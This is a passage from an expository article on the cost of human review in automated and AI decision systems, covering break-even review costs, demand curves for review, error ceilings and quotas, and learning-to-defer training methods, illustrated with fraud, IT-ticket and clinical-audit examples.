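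The method also needs calibrated probabilities. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) studied a related decision, whether software should send an IT support ticket to a department itself or leave this to a person. Gupta set the cost of asking a person at 1 and the cost of choosing the wrong department at 5. With these costs and calibrated confidence, the software should decide whenever it is at least 80% sure. But for one simple classifier, the lowest-cost cutoff of the five tested on the tuning data was 60%, because the tickets it rated between 60% and 80% went to the right department more than 80% of the time. Treating that 60% cutoff as calibrated would imply that asking a person costs 2, twice Gupta's figure.

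The share of reviewed cases that people deny is a weaker clue. The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* found that merchants screen 21% of orders by hand and decline 18% of those, or about one in every five or six. This is an average over the whole review band. In the worked example, the firm reviews about seven cases on average for each bad one it finds, but would review 40 for each bad one at the lower threshold for perfect reviewers. Ravelin advises merchants to aim for an even split between approvals and denials after review, which suits a firm whose two errors cost about the same. With the costs in the worked example, a review saves the most when one case in six is bad.

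The price implied by a rule's thresholds is only what a review would have to cost for the rule to make sense. A manager may have chosen the thresholds just to keep the queue short, so the actual cost may differ. Using the implied price to defend the rule would be circular, because the price is derived from the rule.

### What an interruption costs

A review costs more when it interrupts other work, as it does for a programmer whose coding agent asks for permission, but not for a fraud reviewer whose job is to review cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that the programmer's time costs $90 an hour. Reading and answering the request takes 20 seconds, or 50 cents, which is the only part of the cost that a log of response times would show. If the programmer then needs five minutes to get back into the work, the interruption costs another $7.50 and r is $8.

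Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user or schedule the meeting, and it chose the option with the highest expected value. This again gives two probability thresholds. The program asks when its estimate falls between them, and that range shrinks if a question is more disruptive.

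In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible asked office workers to go through recordings of their own work, mark how disruptive an interruption would have been at each point, and say how much they would pay to avoid one. The researchers then trained models to predict this cost from signs such as computer activity and calendar entries.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao et al., 2026) surveys more recent systems that can stay silent, ask, help or act without an instruction. Its model has separate costs for interrupting a person and for asking a question, and the system has to estimate the person's attention and workload. The same permission request might cost almost nothing between two tasks and several dollars during a difficult one, so a single value of r is a crude approximation for such a system.

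Stated values may be too high because people don't have to pay them, and people often ask for more to accept a nuisance than they would pay to avoid it. The worker's annoyance can also differ from the employer's loss. A firm could check the answers by saving up an agent's less urgent questions for some workers, sending others each question at once, and comparing how much work the two groups finish.

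### Ratios that nobody measured

Much of the research does not estimate these costs. Yu and colleagues set the costs of a missed warning, a false alarm and a review at a ratio of 100:3:1, which they describe as illustrative, and also varied the cost of a miss from 1 to 500. Gupta says that the ratio of 5 to 1 is an assumption and that an organisation must estimate its own costs before using the method.

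To set its thresholds, a firm only needs to know the cost of a review relative to the cost of each kind of error. If a review costs one fortieth of a wrong approval and one eighth of a wrong denial, the thresholds are the same whether the firm counts in dollars or in minutes. The firm still has to estimate those ratios. Gupta cites industry averages for North America of $17.19 for a support ticket handled by phone and $37.52 for one handled in person. These averages don't provide the ratios because they cover the whole ticket, while Gupta's review is only the decision about where to send it.

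With the 5-to-1 ratio, asking people about the less certain tickets reduced the average cost by 38%, from 0.763 to 0.472, compared with letting the software decide every ticket. Because the saving depends on the assumed ratio, Gupta tried 16 combinations, varying the cost of asking a person from 0.5 to 2 and the cost of sending a ticket to the wrong department from 2 to 20. In 14 of them, choosing case by case cost less than both full automation and sending every ticket to people. This is good evidence that the approach works over a wide range of costs, but it doesn't show how much a particular organisation would save.

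### Break-even costs

A firm that doesn't know its review cost can calculate the break-even cost, which is the highest cost at which a review is still worthwhile, and then consider whether the real cost could be higher. The break-even cost is the expected cost of the best automatic decision minus the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes. The table shows it for the three groups the firm reviews, leaving out delay and appeals.

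| p | Best automatic decision | Reviewer's mistakes | Break-even direct cost | Minutes at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $10.00 | $2.90 | $7.10 | 8.5 |
| 0.15 | $30.00 | $4.70 | $25.30 | 30.4 |
| 0.40 | $24.00 | $9.20 | $14.80 | 17.8 |

For the other two groups, review wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were free, because reviewers' mistakes would cost more than the automatic decision. If the firm knows only that a review takes between 6 and 15 minutes, it can decide what to do with four of the five groups. It needs a better estimate only for the cases at p = 0.05. The $2.40 estimate, which counted only the wage, would also have led to the right decision for every group, although it was less than half the true cost.

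A break-even cost is only as reliable as the error costs used to calculate it. If a wrong approval cost $100 instead of $200, the break-even cost at p = 0.05 would fall from $7.10 to $2.60, and the firm should then stop reviewing that group.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) calculated break-even costs in July 2026 using 15 public sets of real data, including credit defaults, card fraud, truck failures and medical screening. Each set had between 937 and 284,807 cases, and the rarer class, such as fraud, made up between 0.17% and 30% of them. Seven kinds of model, three calibration settings and ten random splits of each data set gave 3,150 runs.

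The paper uses conformal prediction to choose which cases to review. This method turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at least a chosen share of the time, here 90%. The machine decides if the set contains exactly one answer, and a person decides if it contains both or neither. The standard version can reach 90% overall by doing well on the common class alone, and its sets contained the right answer for only 30.5% of the rare cases. Using a separate cutoff for each class raised this to 92.2%.

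Singh and colleagues then compared this system with a fully automatic one that uses a single threshold chosen from the error costs. They calculated the break-even cost of a review by dividing the reduction in the average cost of errors by the share of cases that people review. For example, if reviewing 20% of cases lowers the average cost of errors by 0.10 per case, a review is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.50. With the cost of a false alarm set at 1, the break-even cost rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a miss rose from 5 to 50.

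The 4.35 is too high to be the value of a review, because a system could instead treat every doubtful case as bad, which would cost at most one false alarm, or 1, per case. The formula AD/(A + D) gives an even lower limit of 0.98. A break-even cost of 4.35 is possible only if the automatic system in the comparison made worse decisions than it would have by treating every doubtful case as bad. The most likely reason is poor calibration. A miss costs 50, so the automatic threshold is about 2%, where small errors in p matter a great deal.

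The reported savings also depend heavily on which figure is used for the automatic system's cost. With a miss costing 10 and a review 0.5, Singh and colleagues report an average cost of 0.313 for their system and 0.510 for the automatic one, a saving of 39%. Elsewhere in the paper they give the automatic system's average cost as 0.340, which would reduce the saving to 8%. A firm estimating its own break-even cost should therefore correct its automatic thresholds first, or it will credit reviewers with savings that better thresholds could have achieved without them.

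## How the price of review changes the share of cases reviewed

A firm can also use break-even costs to work out how many cases it should review at each price. With perfect reviewers, the break-even cost of reviewing a case is the expected cost of its best automatic decision. The firm should review every case whose break-even cost is higher than the price of review. Counting those cases at each price gives a demand curve for review. The table shows this curve for the worked example, which uses invented figures.

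| Price of a review | Values of p reviewed | Cases a day | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $2 | All | 10,000 | 100% |
| $2 to $4 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.90 | 2,000 | 20% |
| $4 to $10 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 | 1,800 | 18% |
| $10 to $24 | 0.15, 0.40 | 800 | 8% |
| $24 to $30 | 0.15 | 500 | 5% |
| Above $30 | None | 0 | 0% |

Lowering the price of review adds cases to the set reviewed and never removes any. Yu and colleagues prove a corresponding result for when the number of reviews is limited. The best policy reviews cases in order of expected saving, largest first, so each extra review is expected to save no more than the one before it.

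The curve also shows how much a price increase adds to the firm's daily cost. At any price between $4 and $10, the firm carries out 1,800 reviews a day, so each extra dollar adds $1,800. The daily cost therefore rises from $25,800 at $5 to $34,800 at $10. Above $10, the firm stops reviewing the cases at p = 0.05, and each extra dollar adds only $800.

Reviewers' mistakes lower demand for review at some prices and never raise it. With the error rates used earlier, a direct cost of $8 would lead to 800 reviews a day instead of 1,800, and even if reviews were free, there would be no more than 1,800 a day.

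### Where the curve is steep

In this example, raising the price of review from $12 to $22 doesn't change how many cases are reviewed, but lowering it from $2.10 to $1.90 adds 8,000 reviews a day, because those cases all have the same p and therefore the same break-even cost of $2.

Real scores vary more, which turns the jumps into slopes. Let F(p) be the share of cases whose probability of being bad is at most p. The review rate at price r is then the share of cases between the two thresholds:

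F(1 − r/D) − F(r/A)

With the firm's costs, a one-dollar increase in r raises the lower threshold by 1/200, or 0.005, and lowers the upper one by 1/40, or 0.025. The review rate falls by the share of cases whose probabilities lie between the old and new thresholds. Suppose the 8,000 safest cases had probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 0.02. Each extra dollar would then remove 2,000 of them from review until the price reached $4. The range at the upper threshold is five times as wide, but few of this firm's cases fall in it. Two firms with identical costs can therefore respond very differently to the same rise in reviewers' wages if their cases are distributed differently.

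Muric and Minton studied the effect of the score distribution in simulations of 10,000 cases each. In the main version, half of the scores came from a distribution concentrated near 0 and half from its mirror image near 1. Assuming perfect reviewers and calibrated scores, they tried 900 pairs of thresholds and judged each pair by its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positive cases found.

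With 20% of cases reviewed, the best F1 was about 0.93. The two distributions imply that the machine alone would reach an F1 of 0.88 and get 12% of cases wrong, so reviewing the first 20% of cases removes about 40% of its errors. Reviewing the next 20% would remove only another 25%.

In the same distributions, a change in the price of review affects the review rate more at some prices than at others. If both kinds of error cost the same and a review costs 40% as much as an error, less than 1% of the simulated cases are worth reviewing. At 18% the review rate is about 20%, and at 12% it is about 40%. Four fifths of the cases have an error probability below 18%, so the review rate rises quickly once the price falls below 18% of the cost of an error.

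Muric and Minton also applied the method to their company's own system for deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1, and it reached an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs reviewed. A different price of review would hardly change the share of pairs reviewed in such a system. But the evidence for its accuracy is weak, because nobody had the right answers for these pairs. The F1 was calculated from the model's own probabilities, so an overconfident model would have produced an equally good figure.

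The choice of measure also affects how much review a system seems to need. In the simulations, a system with most scores near 0 needed far more review to reach a given F1 than one with most scores near 1. Muric and Minton attribute this to lower confidence, but a score near 0 indicates as much confidence as a score near 1. If 70% of the scores come from one distribution and 30% from the other, the machine is wrong about 12% of the time, whichever distribution supplies the 70%. F1 is lower when positive cases are rare because it does not count correct negative decisions. If the two errors cost the same, a firm that counted costs would review the same share of cases in both systems.

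### Price, error ceiling or quota

A firm that can't put a price on review can set a ceiling on the errors in its automatic decisions, or a quota of reviews. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that the best policy has the same form whether the firm uses a price, a ceiling or a quota. The system ranks cases by the expected cost of deciding them automatically and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The threshold equals the price if the firm sets one, but under a ceiling or a quota it depends on the whole mix of cases.

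The next table applies this ranking to the worked example, again with perfect reviewers.

| Reviews a day | Coverage | Error cost of all automatic decisions | Average per automatic decision | Saving per extra review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $49,000 | $4.90 | |
| 500 | 95% | $34,000 | $3.58 | $30 |
| 800 | 92% | $26,800 | $2.91 | $24 |
| 1,800 | 82% | $16,800 | $2.05 | $10 |
| 2,000 | 80% | $16,000 | $2.00 | $4 |
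| 10,000 | 0% | $0 | | $2 |

A price of $5, a quota of 1,800 reviews and a ceiling of about $2.05 on the average error cost all lead to the same policy. With a quota of 1,000, the firm has 200 reviews left after reviewing the 800 cases at p = 0.15 and p = 0.40, and it has to choose at random among 1,000 cases with identical scores. A ceiling of $2.50 also requires random selection, with 507 of those 1,000 cases going to a person. Without random selection, the firm must either exceed the ceiling or pay for 493 reviews that the ceiling doesn't require.

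A firm facing a price for review never has to randomise. If a review costs exactly $10, reviewing a case at p = 0.05 and approving it have the same expected cost, so the firm can review all such cases or approve them all. Under a ceiling or a quota, the firm doesn't have to randomise either if almost no two cases share the threshold score.

The three settings match only if the ceiling weights each error by its cost. Suppose the firm instead requires that at most 1.5% of its automatic decisions be wrong, and leaves the decisions unchanged. To meet this limit with the fewest reviews, it would start with the cases most likely to be wrong. It would review 141 of the cases at p = 0.90, where denial is wrong 10% of the time and errors cost an average of $4 per case. It would review none of the cases at p = 0.05, where approval is wrong 5% of the time but errors cost an average of $10 per case.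 Since each review costs $5, the firm would lose money on the reviews it did and miss the savings from reviewing the cases at p = 0.05.

The settings also respond differently when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a wave of fraud moves 1,000 cases a day from p = 0.01 to p = 0.15. With a price of $5, the number of reviews rises from 1,800 to 2,800. With a quota of 1,800, the new cases displace the 1,000 at p = 0.05, and the firm approves those without review at an extra cost of $5 each. A ceiling also increases the number of reviews, but only by enough to bring the average back down.

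### Reading a price from the risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots the average error, or error cost, of the automatic decisions against the share of cases decided automatically (the coverage). In the worked example, the average error cost rises from $2.00 at 80% coverage to $4.90 at 100%. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, this area is the expected error when the coverage is picked at random, so it includes coverage levels that a given firm would never use.

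The price implied by an operating point is the rate at which risk times coverage rises as coverage increases. At 82% coverage the error cost is 0.82 × $2.05, or $1.68 per case received, and at 92% it is 0.92 × $2.91, or $2.68. Automating another tenth of the cases therefore adds $1.00 per case received, or $10 for each extra case automated. If R(c) is the risk at coverage c, the implied price is R(c) + cR′(c), where R′(c) is the slope of the risk curve. The slope alone would give too low a price because it shows only how the average error cost per automated case changes.

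A firm's ceiling can imply a surprising price for review. The $2.50 ceiling implies a price of $10 per review, four times the figure in the rule, because the ceiling applies to the average automatic decision, while the price applies to the last case reviewed.

Gupta measured a curve for IT support tickets. The table shows results for a simple classifier on 9,567 test tickets. The last column is calculated from Gupta's figures, on the assumption that the people who sort the remaining tickets make no mistakes.

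| Confidence cutoff | Review rate | Wrong departments per 100 tickets | Reviews per extra error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15.3 | |
| 50% | 19.0% | 6.4 | 2 |
| 60% | 29.5% | 3.5 | 4 |
| 70% | 39.9% | 1.9 | 6 |
| 80% | 51.3% | 0.9 | 11 |
| 90% | 66.3% | 0.2 | 22 |

At Gupta's ratio, where an error costs five times as much as a review, more review is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than five reviews to prevent an error. That makes 60% the best of these cutoffs. A 90% cutoff would make sense for a service desk only if an error cost at least 22 times as much as a review. When the cost of a review rose from 0.5 to 2 and the cost of an error stayed at 5, the best cutoff fell from 71% to 42%. Based on the table, this means the review rate fell from about 40% to less than 19%.

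If a model's confidence never varies, the demand curve for review has a single step. In one of Gupta's tests, GPT-4o-mini, a small, older language model, reported 100% confidence on all 1,000 tickets and chose the right department for 46% of them. Because its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, the desk should review every ticket if a review costs less than 54% of the cost of an error, and none if it costs more.

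Error ceilings can produce very high review rates when the same confidence score corresponds to different accuracy on different kinds of case. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) reports a test of Laya, a model that reads a text and picks an answer from a list, on 1,065 synthetic questions. On questions with many options, Laya's average confidence was 95%, but 72% of its answers were right. It was slightly underconfident on most of the others.

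With a single cutoff meant to keep errors at 10%, Laya answered 6.9% of the questions, and 13% of those answers were wrong. A cutoff high enough to exclude the overconfident answers also excluded nearly all the others. After Khan and Misri corrected the confidence scores separately for each type of question, Laya answered 46.3%, and 10.5% of those answers were wrong. Using the original scores with a separate cutoff for each type worked almost as well. The labels came from a language model, so the exact rates may not hold for real questions.

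The same fault did less damage when the system minimised costs at a stated price of review. Correcting it then saved at most 0.028 per question, on a scale where a wrong answer costs 1. A firm with a stated price can always limit its cost per case to that price by reviewing everything, but a ceiling does not limit how much the firm spends to avoid each error.

### Equal accuracy, unequal review

Two AI systems that make the same number of mistakes can need very different amounts of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. One audit question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. Under the READY method, answers below a confidence cutoff go to a clinician. The accuracy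 target applies to the agent and clinicians together, not to the automatic decisions alone.

Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to choose the cutoffs and the other half to test them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict on 72.8% of the first half and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of the cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%.

The difference comes mainly from how well each agent's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. When a right answer and a wrong one were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, where 50% would be chance. In the half of its answers it was most confident about, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% for GPT-5.4. Reviewers of Sonnet 5's work therefore spend less time on answers that were already correct.

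The study set each cutoff to reach 81% accuracy on the first half of the cases, which included a five-point margin meant to ensure that the system would still pass on the second half. It also assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time. By a rough calculation, either agent would need review on 48% or 49% of cases to reach 81% if those cases were chosen at random, but on only about 9% if confidence picked out the errors perfectly. Ranking cases by confidence puts Sonnet 5 roughly halfway between these extremes and GPT-5.4 much closer to random choice.

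The 90% figure for reviewers is an assumption, because no clinician reviewed the cases in the study. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis with other values, and the gap between the two agents depends heavily on which value is correct.

| Assumed accuracy of reviewers | Review rate, Sonnet 5 | Review rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
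| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

The ten-point gap in review rates almost disappears with perfect reviewers. It also narrows, to 41.6% versus 46.9%, if an answer counts as right only when the agent followed the required procedure. Real clinicians may do worse on cases the agent is unsure about than on typical ones, which would raise both review rates. The study is good evidence that accuracy alone doesn't determine the review rate, but the size of the gap is less certain.

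Some of the other differences come from how agents state their confidence. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different percentages, so many of its cases were tied. The only cutoff that met the target sent every case to a person, although reviewing about 53% of cases at random would have been enough. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and ranked its answers better, but it needed review for 61.9% of its cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. Qwen's nearest cutoff gave a combined accuracy of 87.4%, far above the target. Choosing at random which tied cases to review would have avoided much of this extra review.

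### Better models, higher stakes and cheaper review

More accurate models usually need less review, because they leave fewer cases uncertain. Gupta compared four trained classifiers at the same costs, and their review rates can be calculated from the published error rates and costs. The least accurate classifier was right on 81.8% of tickets and needed people to sort about 47% of all tickets. The other three were right on 84.7%, 86.3% and 87.7%, and needed people to sort about 30%, 25% and 23%, respectively. These review rates are approximate because the study tried only five cutoffs, and a finer search raised the 30% to 35%. In the READY study, two systems with 75.7% accuracy needed review for 21% and 22% of cases, while the least accurate system, at 65.9%, needed it for 68%.

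In the worked example, suppose a better model could divide the 1,000 cases at p = 0.05 into 900 at p = 0.01 and 100 at p = 0.41. The number of bad cases would still be 50, but the firm could approve the 900 without review. Its review rate would fall from 18% to 9%, and its daily cost from $25,800 to $23,100.

A better model can also increase the review rate. Suppose the improved model separates the 8,000 safest cases, all of which the firm used to approve, into 200 with p = 0.205 and 7,800 with p = 0.005. The firm would now send the 200 to a person. Its review rate would rise to 20%, but its daily cost would fall by $7,200 because reviewing those 200 cases would cost less than the losses from approving them all.

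Higher stakes increase the share of cases reviewed. Since only the cost ratios matter, tripling both error costs has the same effect on the review rate as cutting the price of review to a third. With error costs tripled and reviews at $5 each, the firm would send every case to a perfect reviewer. A model that halves the number of uncertain cases may therefore not reduce reviews if its owner also starts using it for more serious decisions.

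Cheaper reviews can also increase total spending on review. If better software cut the price from $5 to $3, the firm would review 2,000 cases a day instead of 1,800, and its daily spending on review would fall from $9,000 to $6,000. But at $1.90 it would review all 10,000 cases and spend $19,000. A firm with perfect reviewers would still be better off, because its total cost, including errors, would fall from $25,800 to $19,000.

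## Training a system to decide when to hand over

So far, the firm's reviewers have had the same two error rates on every kind of case. Learning to defer drops this assumption. The system uses past decisions to learn where reviewers err as well as where the model errs, and it hands over a case only if the reviewer's advantage over the model is worth the price of a review.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the system is doing and that the training procedure tries to reduce. Let h be the machine's decision on a case and m the reviewer's decision. Let s be 1 if the system sends the case to a person and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is the average over all cases of

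(1 − s) × (cost of h) + s × (r + cost of m)

A wrong approval again costs A, and a wrong denial costs D. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a general form of this loss in which the review charge r can vary from case to case.

As before, the ideal solution picks the cheapest option for each case, so a case should go to a person if

min(pA, (1 − p)D) > r + e

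where e is the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes on that particular case. If every error costs 1 and a review costs c, the person's chance of being right has to exceed the machine's confidence by more than c.

Two applications from the worked example both have p = 0.40. The cheaper automatic decision is to deny them, at an expected cost of $24 each. One applicant names an employer whom the reviewer can phone, and reviewers make mistakes on such cases at their usual rates. A review costs $14.20, so a person should decide. The other application relies on a scanned bank statement of a kind that is easy to forge, and reviewers miss 30% of the bad cases instead of 10%. Their mistakes alone cost $25.20 on average, so the firm should deny the application even if a review is free. A rule based only on the machine's confidence would treat the two applications alike, because that confidence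 is the same for both.

### Training the predictor and the rule together

Madras and colleagues trained a network with two outputs, a prediction and a probability of handing the case over. The training loss weights the machine's loss by the probability of keeping the case and the reviewer's loss by the probability of handing it over. It can also include a fixed penalty, the review charge, for each case handed over. Once trained, the system hands over any case with a handover probability above 50%.

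Researchers can't train a network directly on the true loss. A network learns through many small changes to its weights, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The true loss changes only when a decision flips, so most small changes leave it the same and a few make it jump. Researchers therefore use a substitute that changes smoothly, called a surrogate loss. A good surrogate is consistent, which means that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the true loss.

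Mozannar and Sontag found a consistent one by treating review as an extra answer. For an approve-or-deny system, the network divides a total of 1 between approve, deny and review, and the system chooses the answer with the largest share. In the simplest version, where all errors cost the same and reviews are free, the loss on one training case is

−log(share of the right answer) − log(share of review)

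and the second term counts only if the reviewer decided that case correctly. The loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to the chances that approving, denying and the reviewer's decision are right.

Suppose denying a case has a 60% chance of being right, approving it has a 40% chance, and the reviewer has a 90% chance. The ideal shares are 32% for deny, 21% for approve and 47% for review. Review has the largest share, so the case goes to a person. If the reviewer were right only half the time, the shares would be 40%, 27% and 33%, and the machine would deny the case itself.

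The loss uses weights to account for unequal error costs and the review charge. It multiplies the term for each answer (approve, deny or hand over) by how much less that answer costs than the most expensive one. Training builds the review charge into the network, so a firm whose review cost rises from $5 to $8 has to train the network again.

Consistency turned out to matter in practice. Mozannar and Sontag extended Madras and colleagues' loss to problems with many classes and proved that this version isn't consistent. When they used it to train a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the network learned never to hand over a case. It soon fitted its training images almost perfectly, so its own loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, and handing over never lowered the total.

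### A fault in the probabilities

If review is free, the system only has to predict whether the reviewer is more likely to be right than it is. A review charge means it also has to estimate the size of that difference, so it needs a calibrated estimate of the reviewer's accuracy.

Mozannar and Sontag's network doesn't give a reliable estimate of the probability that the reviewer is right. If that probability is a, the share of its output that the network should ideally assign to review is a/(1 + a). A share of 47% therefore implies a reviewer who is right about 90% of the time. But nothing in the network keeps this share below one half, and a share of 60% would imply that the reviewer is right 150% of the time. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, showed that the outputs are not calibrated for the reviewer's accuracy and may not be valid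 probabilities. They instead train a separate yes-or-no estimate for each answer and another for whether the reviewer will be right, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 1.

### Leaving the model fixed

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) found a further problem in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Networks trained jointly with a fixed charge fit even their own training data poorly, because the charge gives every possible answer some credit, including the wrong ones. Suppose that the charge for a review is a tenth of the charge for an error, the right answer is certain and the expert gets it wrong. With 100 possible answers, the ideal share of the right one is only 10%, against 0.9% for each of the others, and a network can easily confuse them. With two possible answers, the right one's share is 92% and the wrong one's is 8%. An approve-or-deny system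 has only two possible answers, so it should have this problem much less than the image classifiers in which it was found.

Narasimhan and colleagues proposed two post-hoc methods, which add a rule for handing over to a model that is already trained. Threshold correction estimates, once, the chance that the machine is wrong and the chance that the expert is wrong. It hands over a case when the machine's chance of error exceeds the expert's by more than the charge. Because the charge appears only in this comparison, the firm can change it at any time without retraining. At p = 0.05 in the worked example, where a review breaks even at $7.10, the firm would review cases if a review cost $5 but not if it cost $8.

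The alternative is to freeze the model and train a separate rule for when to hand over. For each past case, training weighs the cost of the machine's error if the case is kept against the cost of the expert's error plus the charge for review if it is handed over. Changing the charge requires retraining the rule but not the model.

In tests on three sets of photographs, both methods did better than joint training at most review rates, especially when few cases went to the expert. At high charges, the jointly trained systems did worse than an ordinary model that handed over nothing. Threshold correction did slightly better on the photographs, and the separate rule did better on artificial data where the model was too simple to estimate probabilities well. The experts were other neural networks, and some were trained only on certain classes, such as dogs, which gave them much sharper strengths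 and weaknesses than most human reviewers have.

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, compare two reweighted versions of the past data, one emphasising cases the model handles well and the other cases the expert handles well. Their method scores each new case by how typical it is of the expert's successes relative to the model's, and sends it to the expert if the score is above a cutoff. The firm can change the review rate by moving the cutoff. It would have to try several cutoffs on past cases to find the one that suits its costs, because the cutoff isn't a price.

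| Method | Where the review charge enters | What a new charge requires |
|---|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | Penalty in the joint loss | Retraining everything |
| Mozannar and Sontag | Weights in the joint loss | Retraining everything |
| Verma and Nalisnick | Absent from the original loss | Adding it when comparing the estimates |
| Narasimhan and colleagues, threshold correction | Final comparison | Changing one number |
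| Narasimhan and colleagues, separate rule | Weights in the rule's loss | Retraining the rule |
| Soen and colleagues | Cutoff on a score | Choosing a new cutoff |

The charge also affects which past cases are useful for training. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that with one expert, equal error costs and free reviews, a post-hoc rule can be learned by training an ordinary yes-or-no classifier on just the cases that only the machine or only the expert got right. In all other cases, handing over does not change the number of errors.

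This shortcut fails once reviews cost money. Suppose that in cases that only the system or only the reviewer gets right, the reviewer is right 80% of the time. If such cases make up half of a group, 100 reviews prevent 40 errors and add 10, a net gain of 30. If they make up a tenth of the group, the net gain is 6. If each review is charged at a tenth of an error, 100 reviews cost as much as 10 errors, so review is worthwhile in the first group but not in the second. The system has to learn how often a review changes the outcome, so its training data must also include the cases that both got right or both got wrong.

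### Several reviewers and the cost of training data

With several reviewers, the system has to decide whether anyone should review a case and, if so, who. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) assign each expert a cost for each case, which can include both mistakes and fees. The ideal rule picks the option with the lowest cost.

Suppose the firm also employs a senior reviewer who costs $12 a case and makes no mistakes. Including the cost of their mistakes, the ordinary reviewers cost $7.90 a case at p = 0.05 and $9.70 at p = 0.15, so they should keep those cases. At p = 0.40 they cost $14.20, and the senior reviewer is $2.20 cheaper. Sending the 300 cases in that group to the senior reviewer saves $660 a day.

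Mao and colleagues introduce surrogate losses with stronger guarantees. Earlier losses for several experts were consistent, but consistency assumes that the model can represent any rule. Real models can't, and minimising those losses could miss a perfect rule even when the model could represent one. The new losses avoid this under certain conditions, both when the predictor and the rule are trained together and when the predictor is fixed.

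All these methods require the experts' decisions on past cases, which can be expensive to collect. Many methods that handle several experts require every expert's decision on every training case. With the firm's two kinds of reviewer, at $5 and $12 per case, that would cost $170,000 for 10,000 cases. Earning this back at $660 a day would take the firm 258 working days.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces this cost by asking at most one expert about each case. The method keeps a set of candidate rules that fit the answers collected so far. For each new case, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to ask them if the rules differ on how well that expert suits the case. It gives the collected answers extra weight to make up for those it skipped. In the paper's experiments, the method matched the accuracy of asking every expert with fewer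 than 40% of the queries. With one randomly chosen reviewer per case, the firm would pay at most about $85,000 and earn it back in 129 days. The method requires the right decision on each training case to be known already, and it often isn't for applications that a firm has denied.

A firm can also fill in missing answers with estimates. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) train one model for the whole team. It takes the reviewer's identity as an input and predicts whether that reviewer will be right. Training it requires only one reviewer's decision per case, which a firm's ordinary records would contain. The full system also keeps each reviewer's workload within set limits. Mozannar and Sontag did something similar for a single expert. They trained a model on human answers for 5,000 photographs to predict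 when the person would be wrong, then used its predictions for another 50,000.

### Asking about part of a case

A review can cover only part of a case. Suppose the firm's reviewers could spend a minute and a half checking only an applicant's identity, at a cost of $1.25. This check catches 60% of the bad cases and wrongly denies 2% of the good ones. At p = 0.05, its total expected cost is $6.01, compared with $7.90 for a full review and $10 for approval. At p = 0.40, it is $33.73, compared with $14.20 for a full review, because the check misses 40% of the bad cases. The firm should use the short check for cases at p = 0.05 and the full review for those at p = 0.40.

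Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested partial review on about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of its evidence. A selection rule then chose which of these scores to replace with human ones, and a statistical model combined the resulting scores to predict the average score the paper's reviewers had given.

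When Tan and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini directly for an overall score, it was off by 1.9 points on average. A statistical model fitted to GPT-5-mini's scores on ten aspects was off by about 0.7, and adding a human score for one well-chosen aspect brought the error below 0.55. With two or three human scores, predictions based on the GPT models were about as accurate as predictions from human scores on all ten aspects. Predictions based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores were less accurate, needed four or five human scores to do as well.

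The best rules chose aspects where the human score was hard to predict from the AI's scores and mattered for the result. Choosing the aspects where the person and the AI were expected to disagree most did worse, because a disagreement about an unimportant aspect doesn't change the result. Asking about the same aspects for every paper also worked better than choosing them paper by paper, probably because there were too few papers to learn a more detailed rule.

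The study didn't measure how much reviewers' time this would save. Nobody asked reviewers to judge only two aspects; a language model extracted the human scores from finished reviews, whose writers had presumably read the whole paper. A reviewer who has to judge only the rigour of the evidence must still read most of the paper, so using 20% to 30% of the human information could take far more than that share of the time. The firm's identity check takes little time because the reviewer can ignore the rest of the file.

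### The Columbia River test

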